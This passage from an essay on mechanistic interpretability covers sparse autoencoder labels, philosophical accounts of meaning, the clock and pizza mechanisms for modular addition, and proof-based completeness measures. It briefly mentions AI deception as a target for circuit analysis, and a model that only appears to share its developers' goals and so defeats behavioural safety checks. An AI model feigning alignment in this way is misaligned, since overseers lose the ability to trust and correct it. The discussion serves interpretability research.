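2. "Fires on most words that start with S, but not on 'short'." The F1 score of 0.81 implies that the latent catches at least 68% of its cases. A more specific latent has absorbed "short", and others may have absorbed more words.
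3. "Adds a direction close to the one that a linear probe uses for the letter S." The similarity is about 0.6. This describes what the latent writes, but a claim about the model's answer would also require zeroing the latent on words where it fires.
4. "In the SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59." Another dictionary may have different gaps.

A feature with a high interpretability score still needs the second stage. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, Tian and colleagues looked at 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability. On new texts written to resemble the ones that activate them, 82 of these latents (6%) fired at most half the time, and 23 (2%) at most a fifth of the time. These latents are few, but their labels don't distinguish them from the rest. Average sensitivity, the share of such new texts on which a latent fires, was 0.92 to 0.94 in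 SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million. These figures exclude latents that fire rarely or that stop firing when their own example texts are shortened. The excluded latents made up about half of the latents in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest.

The decoder direction of the Einstein latent in GPT-2 Small partly decomposes into parts for science, fame and German names, so the latent could represent Einstein himself or just the sum of those parts. That sum wouldn't distinguish him from Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist. The full decomposition also includes a part for words that start with E, which would distinguish the two men, but only by the spelling of Einstein's name.

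A researcher could test what the latent detects by running it on texts about Planck and Edison, who share many of the parts with Einstein, and on texts that call Einstein "the author of general relativity" without naming him. Testing what it contributes would require intervening on the parts, like the intervention that changed Tokyo's currency to the euro but left its country as Japan. The two results can differ, because the encoder might respond only to Einstein while the decoder writes properties that he shares with many others. For now, a defensible label is "fires on references to Einstein, and writes a direction that overlaps with those for science, fame and German names, in the SAE with 49,152 latents".

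### Alone or in relation to other latents

People usually label latents one at a time, as if each had its meaning independently of the rest. This view, which philosophers call atomism, works for finding out when a latent fires, because in a ReLU SAE that depends only on the activation vector and the latent's own encoder weights. It is harder to interpret a latent that doesn't fire. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", someone who doesn't know about the "short" latent will take this as evidence that the word starts with another letter.

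Holism is the opposite view, that an expression gets its meaning from its relations to other expressions. Grindrod (2026) defends a version of it for language models in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. Words with similar meanings have nearby vectors, and on this view meaning depends on the pattern of similarities, not the exact positions. Two models capture the same meaning for "king" to the extent that "king" has the same nearest neighbours in both.

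SAEs suggest a rival account, in which the vector for "king" is a sum of latents such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader". Grindrod replies that rebuilding a vector from parts doesn't make them parts of its meaning. If you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, you can rebuild many words from shared columns, but the columns don't mean anything. Real latents also don't much resemble basic meanings. On the token "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four latents contribute noticeably, and the one for forms of "grow" contributes the most. A random sample of 25 Gemma Scope labels includes video compression standards and pilot credentials. Grindrod concludes that latents are additional units in the same network of similarities as words.

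The paper analogy is convincing about reconstruction, but it doesn't account for interventions. Moving a column from one word to another gives nonsense, whereas swapping the "Texas" latents for the "California" latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "Sacramento", so some groups of latents behave like meaningful parts. The evidence from labels is also limited, since it comes from small samples and mostly from automatic descriptions. Grindrod also sets aside the evidence against canonical units because it covers "just two SAEs", although Leask and colleagues trained eight on GPT-2 alone.

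Nearest neighbours don't give a latent a stable meaning. The Einstein latent's closest neighbours include an Edison latent in the large GPT-2 dictionary, but they include a latent for Wikileaks and Airbnb in a smaller one. If neighbours determine meaning, the Einstein latent means something different in each dictionary. A holist could compare latents with a fixed list of words instead of with each other, but then the similarities between latents would no longer matter.

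Grindrod's account also requires the meaningful directions to be countable, because a network has separate nodes, while a continuous space always has another direction between any two. Grindrod argues that we shouldn't expect a meaningful latent halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", which seems right. But there is another character count between two of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count latents, and moving the activation along that curve changed where the model broke lines. Grindrod allows that a few meanings, such as the threshold for "tall", may be continuous. A network of nodes can only approximate properties like these.

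The paper also discusses an objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that applies to parent and child features. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, the something else should be a possible meaning by itself. But anything that picks out red things already implies that they have a colour, so the "coloured" part seems redundant. Grindrod leaves this unresolved. For vectors, this remainder always exists, because one can subtract the parent's vector from the child's. An H-SAE stores such remainders as sublatents, for example what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. A remainder may have no meaning that a person could name separately, so its label should mention the parent, as in "corgi, given dog".

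### Content as causal role

Many philosophers hold that an internal state gets its content from what it does in the system. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions from earlier work by Harding, one of the paper's authors. A vehicle represents a property in a given task if it meets all of them:

- **Information:** it carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
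- **Misrepresentation:** it can be wrong about the property.

Their example is a variable in the same-different algorithm that records whether two faces have the same expression. It tracks this perfectly, and the algorithm's answer depends on it. If someone sets it to "different" while both faces are smiling, both the variable and the answer are wrong.

The S latent clearly meets the first condition, since you can infer a lot about the first letter from whether it fires. It fails the second on "short", where the model gets the letter from elsewhere. The third is harder to judge, because one could say either that the latent wrongly fails to fire on "short" or that it correctly detects "starts with S and isn't 'short'". Someone can always build an exception into the description this way, as with the network that gets one mismatched pair wrong. One reason to keep the simpler description, which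 Geiger and colleagues suggest, is that the larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it.

By that standard, the broad label "starts with S" doesn't fit the S latent alone. The S latent doesn't activate on "short", but the "short" latent supplies the missing letter, so the rest of the model has no error to correct. The label better describes what the two latents represent together.

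### Labels in other languages and scripts

An automatic label also predicts how a latent will respond to texts that the labeller never saw. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* using Serbian, which has both a Latin and a Cyrillic script. Software can convert one script into the other without loss, so the language, wording and meaning stay fixed. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for each. Karne recorded which latents fired on the last token of each text in Gemma 3 27B, using Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10 to 20.

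Many latents respond to the same meaning in different languages. Of the latents active on either an English sentence or its Russian paraphrase, 39% on average were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. When only the script of a Serbian sentence changed, the overlap was 73%. With a dictionary 16 times larger, the overlaps were lower, but the pattern across layers and comparisons was nearly unchanged. That check measured only which latents the texts share, so it doesn't show that the labels would perform equally well in the larger dictionary.

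To test the labels, Karne took latents that had fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes". The table gives the share of cases in which these latents failed to fire on another version of the same sentence:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian in Latin script | Serbian in Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
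| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for Serbian is about four times that for English. Part of that gap comes from choosing latents that had already fired on the English and Russian versions. That choice doesn't skew the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, where the latents failed 1.35 times as often on Cyrillic as on Latin. Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training. This fits estimates of how common each language and script is on the web, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

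A hand check of 60 failures found that 92% of the labels described the latent's strongest examples at least partly, but the labelled concept was present in only 58% of the sentences on which the latent had failed to fire. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in every form except Serbian Cyrillic. The English version doesn't mention preparing for emergencies, so the label was wrong even where the latent fired. The labels were therefore too broad, because the latents missed some versions of a sentence, and also too narrow, because latents fired on sentences without the labelled concept. The failure rates may also overstate how often a latent misses a whole sentence, because a latent that fired on "Olympic" but not on the last token counts as a failure.

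### What a latent reads and writes

Labels based on activating texts describe what triggers a latent, which is only half of what one might want to know. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work out both halves from the weights, without running any text. For latent $i$ and token $y$, they compute

$$\text{read}_i(y) = e_i \cdot v(y), \qquad \text{write}_i(y) = \text{norm}(d_i) \cdot u(y)$$

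where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder directions, $v(y)$ and $u(y)$ are the model's input and output vectors for the token, and $\text{norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step. Tokens with a high read score tend to switch the latent on, and tokens with a high write score become more likely when it fires. In Gemma 2 9B, one latent at layer 27 promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes word pieces that start with "ex".

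Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens are spelled alike and have similar vectors, and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. By the write score, about 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. These figures don't measure how many latents have a meaning. The cutoffs are medians from one chosen layer, so no more than half of that layer's latents could pass, and a meaningful punctuation latent might fail because "," and ";" have no characters in common. The trends across layers are more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, early latents mostly match input tokens and late ones match output tokens, so a late latent's label should probably mention what the latent predicts.

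The write scores also predicted the effects of zeroing a latent. Liu and Deng zeroed semantic latents on the prompts that activated them most strongly and measured the change in the output score of each latent's top token. The change was larger than for a matched latent in 88% to 100% of pairs. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched ones.

Some latents have functions that no list of tokens would reveal. The same study compared decoder directions with the next layer's attention weights and found latents that affect attention patterns. Zeroing one of these latents changed the attention from its own position by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as zeroing a matched latent did. Someone who labels such a latent from its activating texts may accurately describe when it fires and still miss its function.

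### The same latent with different effects

Zeroing a latent always removes the same decoder direction, but later layers can turn that change into different outputs in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the effects vary in Gemma 2 2B, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 latents. They zeroed a latent in $n$ contexts and computed

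$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

where $v_i$ is the change in the output scores in context $i$, rescaled to length 1. If the latent always pushes the output in the same direction, $C$ is 1. If it helps to copy a word from the prompt, and the word is different each time, $C$ may be close to zero.

Few latents had a consistent direction of effect in any of the SAEs. Latents involved in recalling which country a city is in had fairly organised effects, though these usually spanned several directions. Latents that were active while the model copied words or applied a rule given in the prompt mostly had scattered effects, but they still mattered a great deal. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to groups of words and the model had to give the right label. Zeroing nine such latents in the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing nine similarly active latents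 left it at 93.6% on average.

The contrast between facts and rules comes partly from how the latents were selected. Hoang and colleagues chose the copying and rule latents because they fired on at least 90% of examples, across many different answers, so these latents could hardly have promoted one particular answer. Even so, a clear label and a large causal effect don't guarantee that steering by adding a latent's direction will do the same thing on every prompt.

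### Units of the model's computation

A latent can be easy to label without being one of the variables the model computes with. Conversely, Smith (2024) argues in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that a model could compute entirely with directions in superposition even if many of those directions meant nothing in particular to a person.

A dictionary with one latent for each combination of colour and shape doesn't match the model's computation if later layers use colour and shape separately. It still divides the inputs into sensible cases, and a researcher can test the model's behaviour in each one. But it would help little in predicting what the model does with a combination that has no latent.

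A harder case from forum discussions is a hypothetical model that represents a thousand animals with only fifty attribute directions, so that "elephant" is a particular mixture of size, greyness and so on. A later circuit that recalls facts about elephants may read exactly that mixture. "Elephant" is then both a sum of attributes and a unit for that circuit. Critics reply that such a model doesn't represent an elephant apart from its attributes, and would have trouble with one that was small and pink. Both sides could be right about the same model. Likewise, finding that "Einstein" breaks down into parts doesn't settle whether the model uses it as a unit. A better test is to change the parts while keeping the activation's component along the Einstein direction fixed. If a circuit that recalls facts about Einstein doesn't respond to the change, it probably reads the whole.

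### Wording for three uses

A claim that a latent detects something should give the dictionary, the kind of input tested and the known gaps: "In the 16,000-latent SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S but misses 'short'." This evidence doesn't justify calling the latent "the model's S feature". If the test used only English text, the claim should include that.

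A steering vector's label is only a prediction of its effect, so claims about the effect have to be based on the outputs. One such claim might be "Adding this direction at twice its usual strength made French words more likely on 85 of 100 English prompts, and made the text ungrammatical on 10." The claim should include the strength and the prompts because the effect can change with either. Claiming "This latent controls French" would require consistent effects over a much wider range of prompts, and few of the latents that Hoang and colleagues tested would have them.

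A step in a mechanism can be said to "represent" something only if it meets all three of Harding's conditions. The swap from Texas to California comes close to showing that the "Texas" group meets them. The group is active when the prompt mentions Dallas, and the model's answer depends on it. When the researchers activate "California" instead, the model has the wrong state for Dallas and names that state's capital. It is therefore reasonable to claim that, on this prompt, the group represents the state that the model uses to choose a capital. Claiming this of any single latent in the group would go too far, because the researchers steered the latents together.

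## Deciding whether one level is enough

Even a carefully worded claim about one feature leaves most of a network undescribed. Someone who wants to understand the whole network has to decide when to stop, and people who ask for a "complete" interpretation can mean different things:

- **Exhaustive:** the account leaves out nothing in the computation.
- **Sufficient:** it answers every question its users have.
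- **Graspable:** a person can understand the whole of it.

An account of a network can be complete in one sense and not in another. Suppose a small network is trained to add two numbers modulo 59, where numbers wrap around after 58 as hours wrap around after 12. The list of its weights is exhaustive, because anyone can use it to reproduce every intermediate value, but nobody can grasp it by reading it. The description "it adds modulo 59" is easy to grasp, and it is sufficient for someone who only wants to know the outputs of a network that makes no mistakes, but it omits the mechanism. A table of the network's answers to all 3,481 pairs is neither exhaustive nor easy to grasp, but it is sufficient for the same person even if the network makes mistakes.

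### Where to look for a complete account

The argument for using only the finest level is that a trained network is a fixed calculation, so its weights and input determine every activation and output. Any true coarse statement about the network, such as "this group of latents represents Texas", must then follow from facts at the finest level, and someone who had all those facts would in principle need no other level. Researchers who hoped to find canonical units applied the same idea to indivisible features, which would be easier to read than weights.

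A network's weights can describe it completely without anyone being able to derive every fact that follows from them. Geiger and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which scientists can record and alter any part of a brain without limit. Many philosophers and scientists have argued that most of the work of explaining thought would still remain. Researchers who study neural networks already have nearly this much access, and they still have most of the explaining to do.

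He et al. think a full understanding takes all of Marr's levels, because each one constrains the others. Knowing what problem a system solves narrows the search for its algorithm, and knowing its physical parts rules out algorithms that those parts couldn't run. If the levels conflict, at least one account is wrong. They note that biologists have mapped every neuron and connection of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map alone didn't explain the worm's behaviour. Their main example from AI is deception. Researchers can look for circuits that produce it, but they first have to define what counts as a lie for an AI system, and they can't get that definition from studying circuits.

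Geiger and colleagues are more flexible. They think an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and the right amount of detail depends on the question. The same training run can be correctly described as "stochastic gradient descent", more specifically as "Adam", or more specifically still as "Adam with this learning rate". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea to accuracy by letting the interpreter choose which errors count. The weakness of this position is that an interpreter can make any account look sufficient by choosing easy questions.

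Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), would start at a high level of abstraction. They think AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules, and that the models' behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. They also argue that a short explanation will leave out many rare cases, which is often where the risks are. A large model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured the model, the model could probably have been far smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.

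The size argument is convincing against an account that is meant to be both exhaustive and understood as a whole. It doesn't rule out a long account that people consult one piece at a time, as engineers do with large programs. Losing rare cases is also a problem for representation engineering, since a single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence about past results is harder to answer. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task. Those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. They also cite Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give SAEs lower priority, although the company released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

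Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite starting point, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a practical reason to look inside a model, which is that safety measures based on behaviour can fail if the model only appears to share its developers' goals. This is a good argument against studying behaviour alone, but a weaker one against representation engineering, which also looks at the model's internals.

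Both directions are hard to apply to a whole language model. Sun and Toneva point out that it is hard to write down a candidate algorithm for predicting the next token, and that a search starting from the components may return the entire model as the circuit.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a better place to compare these positions, because the task has an exact definition and researchers have explained the same small networks at many levels. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that their network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the position of 2. This is the right answer, since 5 + 9 = 14 wraps around to 2. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and modulus $n$,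 the network then scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}$$

where the frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. With $k = 1$ on the 12-hour clock, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. Adding the scores from a second circle with $k = 5$ gives the right answer 2 and the best wrong answer 1. Trained networks use several frequencies in this way.

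The algorithm also helped to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. The improvement looks sudden if you measure only the network's behaviour, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) notes that the parts of the network responsible for it form smoothly before test accuracy jumps. Someone who studied only behaviour would have missed this gradual change.

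Also in 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported a different mechanism in similar networks. Instead of adding the two angles, these networks average the two points. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, and the network then doubles the angle of that direction. The drawback is that the average gets shorter as the points get further apart, so the score becomes

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{n}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}$$

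For 5 and 9 on the 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, the first factor is 0.5. For 3 and 9, which are opposite each other, it is zero, so this circle gives no information about the answer. Zhong and colleagues called this mechanism the pizza and the earlier one the clock.

Neither account explained how the network's neurons carried out their part. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for the pizza. Each neuron responds most to its own angle $\phi$, and its output weights are shifted by twice that angle. Adding up the neurons approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle:

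$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi)]\,\cos(t+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(2s-t)$$

Here $s$ is the halfway angle and $t$ is the angle of a candidate answer. The doubling is the change from $s$ on the left to $2s$ on the right. They also found weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which help when the two points are nearly opposite.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock, the pizza and simpler networks without attention all follow one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. If both remainders are 2, for example, the first leaves 2, 5, 8 and 11 as candidates, the second leaves 2, 6 and 10, and only 2 is in both sets.

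A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, but a neuron still responds to a set of candidates that lie near one another on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Combining several frequencies leaves only one strong candidate.

This account predicts how many frequencies are enough. For a modulus of 59 and randomly chosen frequencies, their theorem gives five. The right answer then scores 5 and, with at least 90% probability, beats every wrong answer by more than 0.5. For a modulus of 590, the theorem gives only seven. In their experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The clock and pizza accounts describe what a network does with its frequencies, but don't by themselves predict this growth.

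Seven months later, an overlapping team treated all the neurons with the same frequency as one group in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined hundreds of trained networks, including a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons formed a disc, the shape that averaging produces, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance. Both also depended on the distance between the two numbers, a dependence that was supposed to identify the pizza. The team concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

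If they are right, the clock account was wrong about how these networks combine their inputs, and the clock and the pizza were not simply two ways to carry out one abstract algorithm. The abstract algorithm couldn't have revealed this error because it fits both accounts.

Their argument also combines facts from different levels. At the level of the task, swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the sum, so one would expect the network to treat the two inputs alike. At the level of neurons, each first-layer neuron receives one wave that depends on $a$ plus another that depends on $b$. They prove that a group of such neurons almost always forms either a disc or a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which rules out the clock. This is good evidence for He and colleagues' claim that levels constrain each other.

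Researchers can have every weight of a network and still miss its structure if they lack the right facts about the task. For example, networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because researchers had analysed the networks as if they were adding. Modulo 7, 6 is $3^3$ and 5 is $3^5$, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents. The sum is 8, which wraps around to 2 because powers of 3 repeat every six steps, and $3^2 = 9$ is 2 modulo 7. Once the researchers analysed the numbers by exponent, the weights showed a few clear frequencies, as in addition.

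### What the finished network doesn't explain

*The Discrete-Log Clock* describes the addition algorithm as "fully reverse-engineered", but the trained weights don't show why a network uses some frequencies and not others. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace this to the random weights at the start of training, when each neuron is a mixture of frequencies. They prove, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best-aligned phases grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. Each neuron's output is noisy, but the noise cancels when many neurons with evenly spread phases contribute.

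*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes frequencies are the right way to break down the weights, so it can't explain why training finds them. McCracken and colleagues also don't know why adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own input vectors, reduces the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to roughly its logarithm.

| Level | What it explains |
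|---|---|
| The task | Why the multiplication networks looked disordered until researchers analysed them by exponent |
| Abstract algorithm | Why a much larger modulus needs only a few more frequencies |
| Trigonometric algorithm | Why the right answer gets the highest score |
| Groups of neurons | Why supposed clocks and pizzas look nearly the same inside |
| Single neurons | How the network doubles an angle |
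| Initial weights and training | Which frequency each neuron ends up with |

An account can also identify the algorithm correctly but mispredict the network's behaviour. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks trained with many wrong labels had an accuracy of 0.40%. The phases of their weights still largely followed the trigonometric pattern, and idealised networks built from those phases reached 95.8%. Someone who had identified only the algorithm would have expected the original networks to work. The same study found that the input weights were closer to square waves, which jump between two values, than to the smooth waves of the usual account.

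### Measuring completeness with proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure how much an interpretation leaves out in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turn the interpretation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. The guarantee has to hold even if the interpretation is wrong, so the program uses the worst case for everything the interpretation doesn't explain. With a better interpretation, proving the same minimum should take less computation.

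They tested this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whatever gets the most attention. The table shows the average guarantee from three kinds of proof:

| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
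| Cubic | The network splits into three paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | Also how attention depends on the size of a number | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running all 16.8 million inputs, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof uses more of the interpretation and reduces computation by another factor of 16, but its guarantee loses 25 points because its simplifications are only approximately true of the weights. Guarantees can only be compared between proofs of similar length.

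A weak guarantee can also come from a clumsy proof. Without one algebraic trick for adding up errors, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 34.9%, although the interpretation was the same.

Proofs can help decide between rival accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine permutations of five objects, a task related to modular addition. Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues couldn't derive a useful guarantee of accuracy from either explanation. They then wrote a proof based on their own account, which partly reconciles the two. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than brute force. It gave weaker results for the other 55%, so the account may be incomplete for many of them.

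Strong guarantees are much harder to give for deeper networks, because worst-case errors compound. If each layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the worst-case error after ten layers is 10.23, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, an account short enough to understand may not support a strong guarantee, even when it describes the main mechanism correctly.

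*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a general recipe meant to replace handwritten proofs. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but it reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of latents. For a 33-million-parameter language model, the recipe gave a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

One source of error was that several latents affect the same neuron, and a list of latents doesn't describe their combined effect. The strongest latent supplied only about 30% of the latents' total contribution to a typical neuron. A training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. This suggests that part of what a dictionary leaves unexplained depends on how researchers train it.

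Even a short proof with a strong guarantee covers only the score it is about. A proof about accuracy doesn't show that a person can understand the explanation, or that the explanation accounts for which frequencies the network learned.

### When to stop

Since no account of even these small networks is complete in every sense, researchers should report where they stopped and why. The report should cover:

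1. **The questions.** List what the account must answer, and for which inputs, before starting the analysis. Otherwise it is tempting to keep only the questions that turned out to have answers.
2. **The levels examined.** Include the layers, the dictionary sizes and any levels that were skipped.
3. **Whether the levels agree.** Use the account at one level to predict something at another, then check it. In the networks trained on wrong labels, the algorithm predicted high accuracy and the behaviour showed almost none, so the account needed more work.
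4. **What remains unexplained.** Give a number where possible, such as the reconstruction error, the accuracy lost when the unexplained parts are removed, or the gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy.

A researcher can reasonably stop once the listed questions have answers, the levels agree, and a finer or coarser account no longer changes those answers. For a network that adds modulo 59, the stopping point can vary greatly with the question. If the only question is whether the network gets every sum right, running it on all 3,481 pairs is enough, without any interpretation. Explaining why it is less confident about some pairs requires the pizza account, but not the details of how neurons double an angle. Explaining why it uses a particular frequency also requires the weights from the start of training.
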